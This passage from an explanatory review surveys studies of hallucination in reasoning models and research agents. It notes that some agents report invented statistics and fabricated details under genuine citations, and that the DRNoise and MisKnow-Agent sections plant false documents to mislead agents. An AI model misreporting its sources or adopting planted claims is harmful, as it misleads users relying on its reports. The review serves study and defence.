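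In an early example from 2025, the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek R1 hallucinated more often than DeepSeek V3, which answers directly. Their hallucination rates on Vectara's original summarization leaderboard were 14.3% and 3.9%. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* lists three more pairs in which the reasoning model did worse. The rate was 16.1% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B and 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B, but the gaps for OpenAI's and Google's models were under one percentage point.

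The models in each pair differ in training as well as in reasoning. To separate the two effects, Vectara copied R1's reasoning about each article into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summary. V3's error rate fell slightly, to 3.3%. Adding only "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt lowered the rate to 1.5%. If R1's reasoning contained many invented facts, V3 would probably have repeated some of them, so the problem seems to be in how R1 writes its final summary.

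Vectara suspects that R1 "overhelps" by adding true details that the article doesn't contain. For example, it described the television show *Weekly Idol* as South Korean, which is correct but wasn't in the text. Five people reviewed 50 articles for which Vectara's detector had flagged only one of the two models' summaries:

| Verdict on the summary | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome | 33 | 7 |
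| Other hallucination | 13 | 12 |
| No hallucination | 4 | 31 |

R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3, and 26 of the 27 fall in the first row. These additions are still hallucinations because, like the true budget for the Porto plant, they aren't in the source documents, but they are less likely to mislead anyone. The sample contains only disputed cases, so the proportions may not hold for all of R1's summaries.

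A different judge and a wider set of tasks produced a different ranking. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 9.78% for a later version of R1 and 15.85% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. R1's original result is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

### NoisyBench

Reasoning doesn't protect a model from misleading text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on NoisyBench, which combines 11 data sets on document questions, reasoning problems, tool use and alignment (such as avoiding social stereotypes). It has 2,766 examples in each of four settings: the problem alone, or the problem with a random document, a random chat history, or a hard distractor that a language model wrote for that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 on the problem alone to 70.8 with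 random documents, 62.5 with random chats and 48.0 with hard distractors.

Those averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. With an ordinary mean, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average falls from 80.2 to 57.0, a loss of 29% instead of 38%. The paper's headline figure, an 80% drop for a small model distilled from R1, becomes 45% with an ordinary mean. Much of the 80% drop comes from a score of 0.8 on one tool-use test.

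The three document tests are more relevant here. Scores without added text and then with hard distractors were:

| Model | MultiHop-RAG | MuSiQue | SealQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 | 64.4 → 59.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 | 60.4 → 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 | 60.4 → 37.6 |

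MultiHop-RAG and MuSiQue require a model to combine facts, and the two Gemini models lost between 36 and 51 points on them. The other two models lost much less on these benchmarks but more on SealQA. These results show that reasoning models are fragile, but Lee and colleagues didn't run the same models with reasoning switched off, so the results don't show whether reasoning is the cause.

### Why longer reasoning can accompany more errors

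Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They sorted pairs of questions and added texts into five groups by similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the average number of reasoning tokens rose. Longer added texts did not lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning probably came from confusion over similar text rather than from the amount of text.

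A link between longer reasoning and more errors doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A similar distractor makes a problem harder, and a harder problem can lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Suppose that longer reasoning raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy questions and from 40% to 50% on hard ones. If 80 of 100 short reasoning chains answer easy questions and 80 of 100 long chains answer hard ones, the short chains will be right 80% of the time and the long ones only 59%. Longer reasoning would look harmful even though it helped with both kinds of question. A fair test has to vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the question and the distractor the same.

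The paper's attention analysis has a similar limitation. It uses simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant details added. One question mentions a cat and a dog, then gives a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered wrongly, its attention to the irrelevant details was much higher than when it answered correctly. This fits the earlier account of how distractors draw attention from the evidence. But Lee and colleagues only observed attention in one small model, and a model's attention to a distractor may also rise because its reasoning has already gone wrong. As a remedy, they propose a training reward for identifying the helpful passage, which a later section covers.

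### The same model with reasoning on and off

The clearest comparisons use one model on the same questions and change only the reasoning. Yu and colleagues surveyed 58 sources, looking for a case in which a single change improved a model's reasoning but made it less factually reliable under matched conditions, and found none. Many of the studies had changed several things at once or had not measured reasoning ability separately, so the survey doesn't settle whether improving a model's reasoning can make it less reliable.

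Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, provide some of the most recent pairs. They asked about worlds whose true state software can verify: grid maps with objects and hazards, chess positions, and the logs of a Linux computer. The logs are closest to document work, with 529 questions about up to 60,000 characters of text. These are the shares of wrong answers with reasoning off and then at medium effort:

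| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer logs | 20.8% → 17.8% | – | 13.6% → 5.9% |
| Chess positions | 39.7% → 19.8% | 33.3% → 24.7% | 48.3% → 0.3% |
| Grid maps | 7.2% → 7.7% | 5.9% → 6.4% | – |

On the logs, Sonnet's error rate kept falling as effort increased, reaching 13.8% at the maximum. Sonnet improved on every type of question, including those that required connecting separate parts of a log, such as a list of running programs and a list of files. Most of GPT-5.5's improvement came from the lowest effort setting.

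On the grid maps, reasoning reduced errors about visible objects but increased errors about what would happen next. Sonnet's error rate on these predictions rose from 19.7% to 24.0%, and Opus's from 20.1% to 25.2%. The paper suggests that a long simulation gives a model more chances to invent intermediate events. That can't be a general rule, because reasoning helped all three models on chess questions about the result of a hypothetical move, though it helped Opus only slightly.

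The comparison on the logs probably overstates the benefit of reasoning, because models without reasoning could write at most 256 tokens while reasoning models could write about 16,000. Other on/off comparisons may understate it, because turning reasoning off doesn't always stop it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still averaged 4,062 tokens per mathematics competition problem with reasoning off, and 11,394 with it on.

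Reasoning may help less when a single passage contains the answer. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested models on German texts about Aventuria, a fictional world they had little prior knowledge of. On questions that needed only one passage, answers produced with reasoning disabled received the highest average rating. Developers of document systems should test whether reasoning is worth the extra time for simple lookups.

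### Reasoning, doubt and weak sources

More reasoning can also make a model less likely to answer that it can't tell. About a fifth of the HalluWorld log questions had "cannot determine" as the right answer. On these, GPT-5.5 did worse at low, medium and extra-high effort than with no reasoning, but best at high effort. Sonnet 4.6 improved on these questions with reasoning, so the effect isn't universal. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a related change in Qwen3 models used to detect hallucinations in text. With reasoning on, they found more errors in one of the paper's two data sets but reported uncertainty less often. That helps when the answer is available but is a risk when it isn't, as with the cost of the Porto plant.

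Reasoning also doesn't reliably expose a bad source. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. The models largely ignored sources whose methods made no sense. But if the methods sounded plausible, a source with impossible statistics influenced the models almost as much as one with valid statistics, whether or not they reasoned. Reasoning slightly increased the advantage of a plausible presentation for three of the four models. A few lines of arithmetic could reveal an impossible statistic, so the models apparently didn't use their reasoning to check the numbers.

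### Combining documents that conflict

Reasoning should be most useful when an answer requires several documents. To calculate the percentage growth in Tarnbrook Instruments' workforce from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, a model must take 365 from one annual report and 412 from another, reject the press article's 640, and divide the increase of 47 by 365 to get 12.9%. Writing down these steps keeps each number next to its date.

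Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, tested this kind of work on real web searches that return conflicting, outdated or unhelpful results. Their hardest set has 111 questions. They ran three OpenAI models with web search at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% (2 right) | 2.7% (3 right) | 1.8% (2 right) |
| o4-mini | 6.3% (7 right) | 5.4% (6 right) | 4.5% (5 right) |
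| o3 | 11.7% (13 right) | 17.1% (19 right) | 14.4% (16 right) |

Pham and colleagues conclude that more reasoning brings no reliable gain, and suggest that longer chains of reasoning can amplify misleading search results. The first conclusion is reasonable, but o4-mini's score fell by only two questions from low to high effort, which is too few to show harm. Effort may also change how a model searches, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of effort on how it reads.

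Newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 answered 43.2% of the same questions correctly at its best setting. On a broader set of 254 questions, GPT-5 scored 37.8% without search and 63.8% with it. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 20.5% on the broader set with search, and o3 scored 32.7%. These comparisons favour the reasoning models, because Pham and colleagues chose the hardest questions by discarding any that GPT-4.1 and several similar models could answer.

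DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the broader set fell from 22.4% without search to 11.0% when the researchers inserted noisy Google results into its prompt. The drop was concentrated in older questions, which R1 could more often answer from memory, while its accuracy improved on questions about 2025. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed with the same method, from 15.0% to 14.6%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 19.3% and 15.4% for what appears to be the same R1 comparison, so R1's drop may be smaller.

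The task is still hard without the noise. Given only the pages that supported the right answer, o3-mini scored 56.7%, R1 49.2% and GPT-4.1 48.0%. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) found that models did better on science problems when given the necessary concepts directly than when they had to extract them from documents, and the gap was usually larger for problems that required more steps. Reasoning ability therefore only partly helps a model that hasn't extracted the right material.

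### Tests that use memory alone

Some claims about reasoning and hallucination are based on tests that supply no documents, such as OpenAI's PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people. The reversed rankings on the FACTS tests suggest that such scores are weak evidence of how well a model keeps to the documents it is given.

Even on memory tests, reasoning both creates and corrects errors. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on changed 12.32% of the answers from wrong to right and 5.38% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 24.7% to 31.6%. The paper calls the newly wrong answers "thinking-induced hallucination". Some of them may be due to chance, since a model that samples its words can give different answers in two runs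 at the same setting.

How a model was trained also matters. Yu and colleagues describe a comparison of 12 reasoning systems with their non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions. All four systems that learned from worked demonstrations before reinforcement learning (training by reward) did better than their counterparts on both sets. Most of those trained by reinforcement learning alone, or on another model's outputs, did worse on both. As with R1 and V3, the paired systems differed in several ways, but the results don't fit well with the idea that reasoning itself always makes factual answers less reliable.

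A model can also reason badly from facts it has. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether familiar associations override a decisive detail. One question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions like this, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

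In a second test, a description fitted two similar scientists except for one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.23% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models made many of these errors even when they could state the relevant facts correctly if asked separately, so missing knowledge can't explain them all.

Hu and colleagues explain this with a theorem in which the model favors the association that is more common in its training data. If a misleading association were nine times as common as the right one, the odds of the wrong answer would be at least about nine to one. But the theorem assumes that, once the prompt has named the two options, the rest of it doesn't change the balance between them. It therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the decisive detail, but not why the model ignores it. The experiments are more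 useful, even though they used no retrieved documents, because the car wash question contains its own decisive detail, as a document would, and a model that overlooks it starts reasoning from a false assumption.

### How an early assumption becomes evidence

A model's reasoning becomes part of its context, so each step can draw on earlier steps as well as on the documents. Suppose someone asks what the Porto plant will cost per current employee of Tarnbrook Instruments. A model might reason as follows:

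1. The company plans to open a plant in Porto. The memo supports this.
2. The Porto plant will cost €30 million. No document supports this, because the figure belongs to Tarnbrook Foods.
3. The company has 412 employees. The annual report supports this.
4. €30 million divided by 412 is about €72,800. The arithmetic is correct.
5. The plant will therefore cost about €72,800 per employee.

The original web page names the other company, which gives the model a reason for doubt. Step 2 leaves out that name and matches the question better than any of the documents, so the model may now give it more attention than the real evidence. Every later step agrees with step 2, so the model would have to return to the web page to find the mistake, because rereading its chain wouldn't reveal it.

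Yu and colleagues stress that a repair must correct every step that depends on the error. In one of their cases, a model had to find the remainder when a product of four numbers is divided by 33. It gave 29 instead of 1 as the remainder for 1,024, made three similar mistakes, and used the wrong values in its later calculations. Its final answer of 27 (the right one is 3) was consistent with its reasoning, so a consistency check would have missed the error. They also cite an audit in which correcting a step did not always correct the final answer.

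*PHRBench* (2026) tests how a false statement in the context affects models' answers, using 460 science and programming questions with either a relevant true statement or a relevant false one added. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false statements. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Models seldom identified the false statement, corrected it and then reached the right answer.

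In several model families, the larger models lost more points, although they also corrected false statements more often. They lost more partly because their scores were higher to begin with. The loss doubled from 4 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 8 for the largest, but it was about 15–16% of the score for both. The test is limited as evidence about long reasoning because the researchers planted the errors and the average response was at most about 415 tokens long.

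Whether a longer chain is riskier depends on how often the model catches its own mistakes. As with the 30-claim answer described earlier, a 1% risk of an unsupported claim at each of 30 independent steps gives a 26% chance of at least one. If the model catches half of the unsupported claims before using them, the chance that at least one survives falls to 14%. With the same checking, doubling the chain to 60 steps raises that chance to 26%. Real errors aren't independent, and a model that checks a claim only against its own earlier steps may catch very few of them.

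## How research agents lose track of the evidence over many searches

A research agent can build on a false premise just as a single chain of reasoning can, but an agent's premise also influences what it looks for next. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out how much the Tarnbrook plant in Porto will cost. The agent works in a loop, and at each step it can pick up a false claim or lose a source:

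| Step | What the agent does | How a false claim can enter | How the agent can lose a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Splits the question into smaller ones | The plan assumes something unchecked, such as that a budget exists | The plan omits a question, so the agent never looks for the answer |
| Search | Writes a query and picks pages from the results | A misleading page matches the query well | The query's wording misses the right page |
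| Read | Picks out what seems relevant | The model gives the Tarnbrook Foods figure to the wrong company | The model skips the table or footnote with the right figure |
| Take notes | Condenses what it has read | A guess goes into the notes as a finding | The notes keep a figure but drop its date or web address |
| Search again | Chooses the next query using the notes | The new query looks for support for an early mistake | The agent stops before it reaches the page that would correct it |
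| Write | Turns the notes into a cited report | The model fills a gap between two notes | A citation disappears or ends up on the wrong sentence |

The agent repeats the middle steps until it decides it has enough information. Long research produces more text than fits comfortably in the context, so by the time the agent writes, it may have little left in context besides its notes.

### One false document among the records

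*DRNoise* (2026) tests how a single false page affects this loop. It has 100 tasks, each with two chains of business records. No single record states the answer, but either chain is enough to work it out. An agent attempts each task twice, first with the records mixed into a large collection of background pages, and then with the same collection plus one document that directly states a wrong answer.

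One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. In the first chain, a directory matches vendor codes to names, and other records show when certificates expire, when each shipment was due and when it arrived. The second chain uses payment accounts and gate times instead. Both chains lead to Brindle Components. The added document, a short review in a trade publication, names Orison Fabrication instead.

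Averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Right answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost the least only because it had solved few tasks to begin with. The problem also appeared in another agent program, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%.

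In one pair of runs examined in detail, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks without the false documents and 12 with them. When the false documents were present, it always retrieved the false document and at least one true record. But its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in only 16 tasks instead of 45. It apparently stopped searching because the false document stated an answer. Complete chains are an imperfect measure of good research, because without the false documents GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks but retrieved a complete chain in only 45. It may have solved some tasks by combining parts of both chains, or by narrowing down the candidates and guessing.

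When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once, with no searching, it solved all 100 tasks without the false summary and 91 with it. In the search version, the false summary had changed 68 right answers to wrong ones. Since GPT-5.4 failed only nine tasks without searching, it must have solved at least 59 of those 68. It could therefore reconcile the evidence in most of the cases where the agent had failed to. The comparison somewhat overstates this ability, because the version without searching also left out the background pages, leaving about 17 documents per task.

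An agent can also fail without stopping early. In another supplier task, GPT-5.4 searched nine times with the false document present and only five times without it. Its results showed twice that a shipment from Rook Machining was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. They also contained enough information to identify the right supplier, Palisade Coatings. The agent still gave the false document's answer, Rook Machining. The researchers chose this trace and two others to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the three cases don't show how common each kind is.

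### Instructions, authority and easier evidence

Several changes to the set-up reduced the damage. These results are for GPT-5.4 with a false document present, and the last column covers the 81 tasks it had solved without one:

| Change | Tasks solved (of 100) | Right answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69.1% |
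| Warning about summaries | 67 | 19.8% |
| Requirement to cite two records | 64 | 21.0% |
| A true report also states the answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| False claim in a forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |

The general instruction was to check that the documents supported the answer and to keep searching after finding the first plausible answer. The two successful prompts were more specific. One warned that some documents might be summaries containing a direct answer, and instructed the agent to trust the underlying records if they disagreed with a summary. The other required the agent to cite at least two underlying records before answering.

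Those two prompts describe the weakness built into the test, so the paper treats them as probes of what the model can do, not as fair defences. Someone with an ordinary research question seldom knows which kind of document will be wrong. For Tarnbrook's headcount, the annual report is a high-level document that states the answer directly, and it is correct. The result for the general instruction is therefore a better guide to what a cautious user could expect.

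In the authority test, an official audit report did no more harm than the trade review. The anonymous forum post did less, but it still overturned more than half of the right answers. The post also hedged its claim, so its weaker effect may come partly from the wording.

These tasks may make the agents look worse than they would on the open web. The agent has to piece the right answer together from a chain of records, while the wrong answer is stated outright. On the web, some page often states the right answer too. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a true report that stated the answer, the score rose to 63. The scoring also accepts only one exact answer, so an agent that reported the disagreement would get no credit. GPT-5.4 is also older than the GPT-6 models. The test shows that one document can easily mislead a capable agent, but it doesn't measure how often that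 happens in practice.

### How small chances of stopping add up

*DRNoise* includes a simple model of stopping. Suppose an agent has read the false claim and needs m more checks to rule it out. Before each check, there is a probability s that it stops and gives the false answer. It gets past one such point with probability 1 − s, and past all m with probability (1 − s)^m, so

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)^m.

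With s = 0.2 and m = 4, this is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Other values give:

| Chance of stopping before each check | 2 checks | 4 checks | 8 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% |
| 20% | 36% | 59% | 83% |

An agent that usually keeps searching at each step can still fail most of the time if the truth takes many steps to establish. Raising the search limit doesn't help, because this agent stops on its own before reaching it.

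The formula assumes that s is the same at every point, that every search turns up the next piece of evidence, and that the agent never repeats the false claim once it has the evidence against it. Real searches often fail. If a search succeeds with probability p, an agent with unlimited searches completes all m checks with probability

[(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]^m.

With s = 0.2, p = 0.5 and m = 4, the formula gives (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 20%, so the agent gives the false answer about 80% of the time. The Rook Machining case breaks the third assumption, which would raise the risk further. The paper did not estimate s, p or m for any real model, so the formula explains how the failure could arise but does not predict how often it does.

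*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) measured early stopping directly, though only in small models. They used questions that require several facts and had a separate model check whether the retrieved text covered each fact. An agent running Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon on 51%, 64% and 79% of the questions in three data sets. On the 511 HotpotQA questions where this happened, making it continue raised the share of exactly right answers from 16.2% to 32.3%. The 3-billion-parameter version instead kept searching until it hit the limit on 78–88% of questions.

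Telling an agent more about when to stop may not fix this. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, regardless of what it had found. Agents that knew their search budget tended to stop when it ran out. Roh and Han's approach seems more promising because it takes the decision away from the agent. It lists the facts the question needs and lets the agent stop only when a checker has found support for each. This depends on the list being right, and the approach was tested only on collections that contained the evidence.

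### False conclusions in full reports

The *DRNoise* tasks have one-line answers, but most people use research agents to write reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built MisKnow-Agent, a system that invents a false conclusion for a research question and writes documents that support it. One question was how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. The false conclusion was that a 2024 release of the chemistry program Gaussian had a new setting that solved the problem and raised accuracy by at least 17.3%.

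The study tested two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, on 100 questions. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if the report endorsed it. A model judged whether each report did, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

With no false document, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion, which is unsurprising because the conclusions were too specific to arise by chance. With a single document, 54.7% did. Further documents made little difference, with the average peaking at 61.0% for three. The other conditions, each with up to three documents, gave these averages:

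| What varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| When the documents appeared | At the first search 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Apparent authority of the source | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |

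Timing has by far the largest effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent that meets a false claim early has time to find evidence that challenges or displaces it. Displacement would be less reassuring, because an agent that merely forgets a false page could forget a true one in the same way. Either way, results from a search made just before writing need more checking than earlier ones, because no later search can expose a mistake.

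This seems to conflict with *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which found that research agents made less use of what they retrieved in later stages, even when it was more relevant, a pattern it calls an anchor effect. The two findings can both hold because Zhan and colleagues observed ordinary pages, many of which would have added little to what the agent already had, while Zhu and colleagues added pages that offered a complete and striking answer.

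Two models can adopt false conclusions at similar overall rates for different reasons. Using WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a false document for 72% of the questions and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those cases, or 55% overall. Qwen3.5-397B retrieved one for 98% of the questions but adopted its conclusion in only 51% of those cases, or 50% overall. Better search results would therefore help Qwen3.5-397B most, while Intern-S1-Pro would benefit most from better judgement.

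Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, adopted 27% of the false conclusions when given one document and 54% when given three. It adopted only 8% when the sources had low authority. These results are only roughly comparable with those for the open-source agents, because Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents as the user's own files, which the agent may have treated as more trustworthy than web pages.

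Documents were included only if all three models used in the open-source agents had correctly identified them as misleading when asked to check them with a search tool. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often models detect falsehoods in general, but it does show that these models could recognize the false claims they later endorsed. As with GPT-5.4 and the full set of records, the agents failed to use an ability their models had.

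### Defences before, during and after research

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, where 60–76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion. The first was a prompt, given before the research began, to treat every retrieved claim as unverified until a primary source or independent sources supported it. This reduced the range to 37–57%. The second was another agent, running the same model, that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it. With this defence, 20–58% of reports adopted the false conclusion.

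Combining the two defences left the false conclusion in 15–62% of reports, depending on the model. The combination worked better than either defence alone for two of the models, but worse for Intern-S1-Pro, at 62% compared with 57% and 58%. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation. A checker with access to other sources might do better, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one.

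*DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the agent is still researching. The system records which evidence supports each claim and which plans and draft passages depend on that claim. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a model predicts how hard it would be to reverse, and the system blocks the conclusion if the risk is too high. If later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the system withdraws it and everything that relied only on it. In the Tarnbrook case, if the agent discovered that the €30 million belonged to another company, the system would withdraw that figure and any cost per employee calculated from it.

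In tests with GPT-4o, later evidence invalidated 31.7% of the conclusions accepted by an ordinary agent and 13.1% of those accepted by DeepRewind. This measure favours DeepRewind because it uses the same rule that DeepRewind uses to withdraw conclusions. The quality of the final reports is better evidence that the method helps. Across four models, including GPT-5.4, DeepRewind raised the share of expected findings that appeared in the reports by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the share of reported findings that were correct by an average of 3.1. The improvement is worth the 14% of extra time it took, though GPT-5.4 still reported only about 40% of the expected findings on the easier of the two tests.

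An agent can also mislead without reading anything false. If the first few pages it reads favour one side of a medical question, its later queries may find more pages that favour that side, and the report may be one-sided even though every citation is accurate. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) treats the pages an agent reads as a selective sample and estimates which side the available documents favour as a whole. On questions from systematic reviews, its estimate was 9.2% closer to the true average than the plain average of the pages the agent had read. This method needs a known set of candidate documents, which the open web doesn't provide.

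### What the notes leave out

When an agent's history becomes too long, many systems replace the older part of it with a summary that the model writes itself. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) checked 26,881 entries in such summaries, produced while an agent worked with simulated apps. It found that 3.4% of recorded identifiers, such as names and numbers, had no source in what the agent had seen, compared with 67.7% of to-do list items. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that judged the entries tended to be too strict.

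A to-do item is a plan, so the history won't normally state it. But a plan can contain an assumption, and after the summary replaces the history, the agent can't tell the assumption from the plan. For example, "Confirm the €30 million budget for Porto" presents another company's figure as Porto's. Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that followed a particular summary entry, and only 4 of those entries had any support.

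One fix is to delete entries without a source each time the agent condenses its history. Depending on the model and the test, this raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. The method wouldn't remove a false claim that came from a retrieved page, because that claim has a source. It also accepts anything in the previous summary, so an error that survives once will count as supported from then on. The tests used office and app tasks, where the agent acts on its notes more directly than when it writes a report.

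*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that even an accurate summary may preserve a conclusion but omit the evidence needed to revise it. If the notes contain only "640 employees", an agent that later finds the annual report cannot tell that the first figure came from a newspaper. The notes therefore need each page's publisher and date, as retrieved passages do, and agents should keep the original pages where they can reopen them.

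### Which step introduces the errors

Zhan and colleagues examined the visible research steps of six agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. On 100 test questions, 10–15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything they had retrieved, and another 7–21% cited a document that didn't support them. The questions were chosen because they provoke errors, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see.

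The paper also describes errors that lead to further errors. In the agents from OpenAI and Google, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the research, partly because an error has to come before the ones it leads to. By the paper's count, at most 1.8% of the agents' planned steps were based on an earlier hallucination, so most errors did not redirect the search, though they can still reach the report through the notes.

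In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences back through three open-source systems that divide the work among several models. A searcher extracts or summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. They compare this to a game of telephone. Of the sentences in the final reports that needed a citation, 58.7% had one that supported them in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit.

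Their method first compares a sentence with the material that the model writing it had received. The sentence can fail in four ways: the material doesn't support it, the supporting material had no citation, the sentence itself has no citation, or its citations are incomplete. If it passes, the method moves back to whichever model supplied the supporting passage and repeats the test. It stops at the first error or at an original web page. Testing each model separately on a sample of its output gave these error rates:

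| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft by a separate reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Models were fairly reliable when they used one page and much less reliable when they combined several. The type of model also matters. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as orchestrator and a small model for the notes, while TrajectoryKit used a small model throughout. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often invented statistics attributed to real sources.

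In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports were traced to the orchestrator, even though it made fewer mistakes than the researcher. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were lost or incomplete citations, and the rest were hallucinations. The tracing starts from the finished report and stops at the first fault it finds, so if both the researcher and the orchestrator mishandled a claim, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The true share of errors that began earlier is therefore probably higher than the tracing shows. The labels also matched those of human annotators in only 76% of 50 sentences.

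Errors from earlier steps can be harder to spot because they come with real citations. In one AI-Q run, the searcher summarized several articles about a new US Space Force office and added that the office would share tracking data through joint databases, a detail that appeared in none of the articles. The researcher repeated this and attached the articles' web addresses. The orchestrator then summarized the researcher's notes accurately, so the final report contained an invented plan with links to genuine articles. Checking that links work can catch invented web addresses, but it would not catch this error.

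Hirsch and colleagues tried two small changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages they cited. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The share of properly cited sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction, and neither change lowered the overall quality score. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gains could be partly chance. Both changes are simple enough to try anyway, and the extracts also let the orchestrator work from the source's own words.

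## Checking claims and citations during and after writing

The invented detail in AI-Q's report on the Space Force office came with links to genuine articles, so testing the links would have revealed nothing wrong. A full check of a citation asks whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether it is reliable on that point. These sentences about Tarnbrook Instruments show the difference:

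| Sentence | Cited source | Exists? | Supports the sentence? | Reliable on this point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Porto plant will cost €18 million. | An invented page on the company's website | No | – | – |
| The Porto plant will cost €30 million. | Tarnbrook Foods website | Yes | No | – |
| The company had 640 employees at the end of 2025. | Press article | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company had 412 employees at the end of 2025. | Annual report | Yes | Yes | Yes |

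The press article is the hardest case, because the link works and the article gives exactly the figure in the sentence. A checker can find the mistake only by comparing the figure with another source, here the annual report. Software can easily test whether a link works, but checking whether a source supports a claim means reading it, and judging whether the source is reliable means knowing who published it and what other sources report.

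### Links to pages that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, from April 2026, measured how often cited web pages don't exist. Its main comparison covers two research agents and eight models with web search on 100 research questions in English and Chinese. All of these systems have since been superseded.

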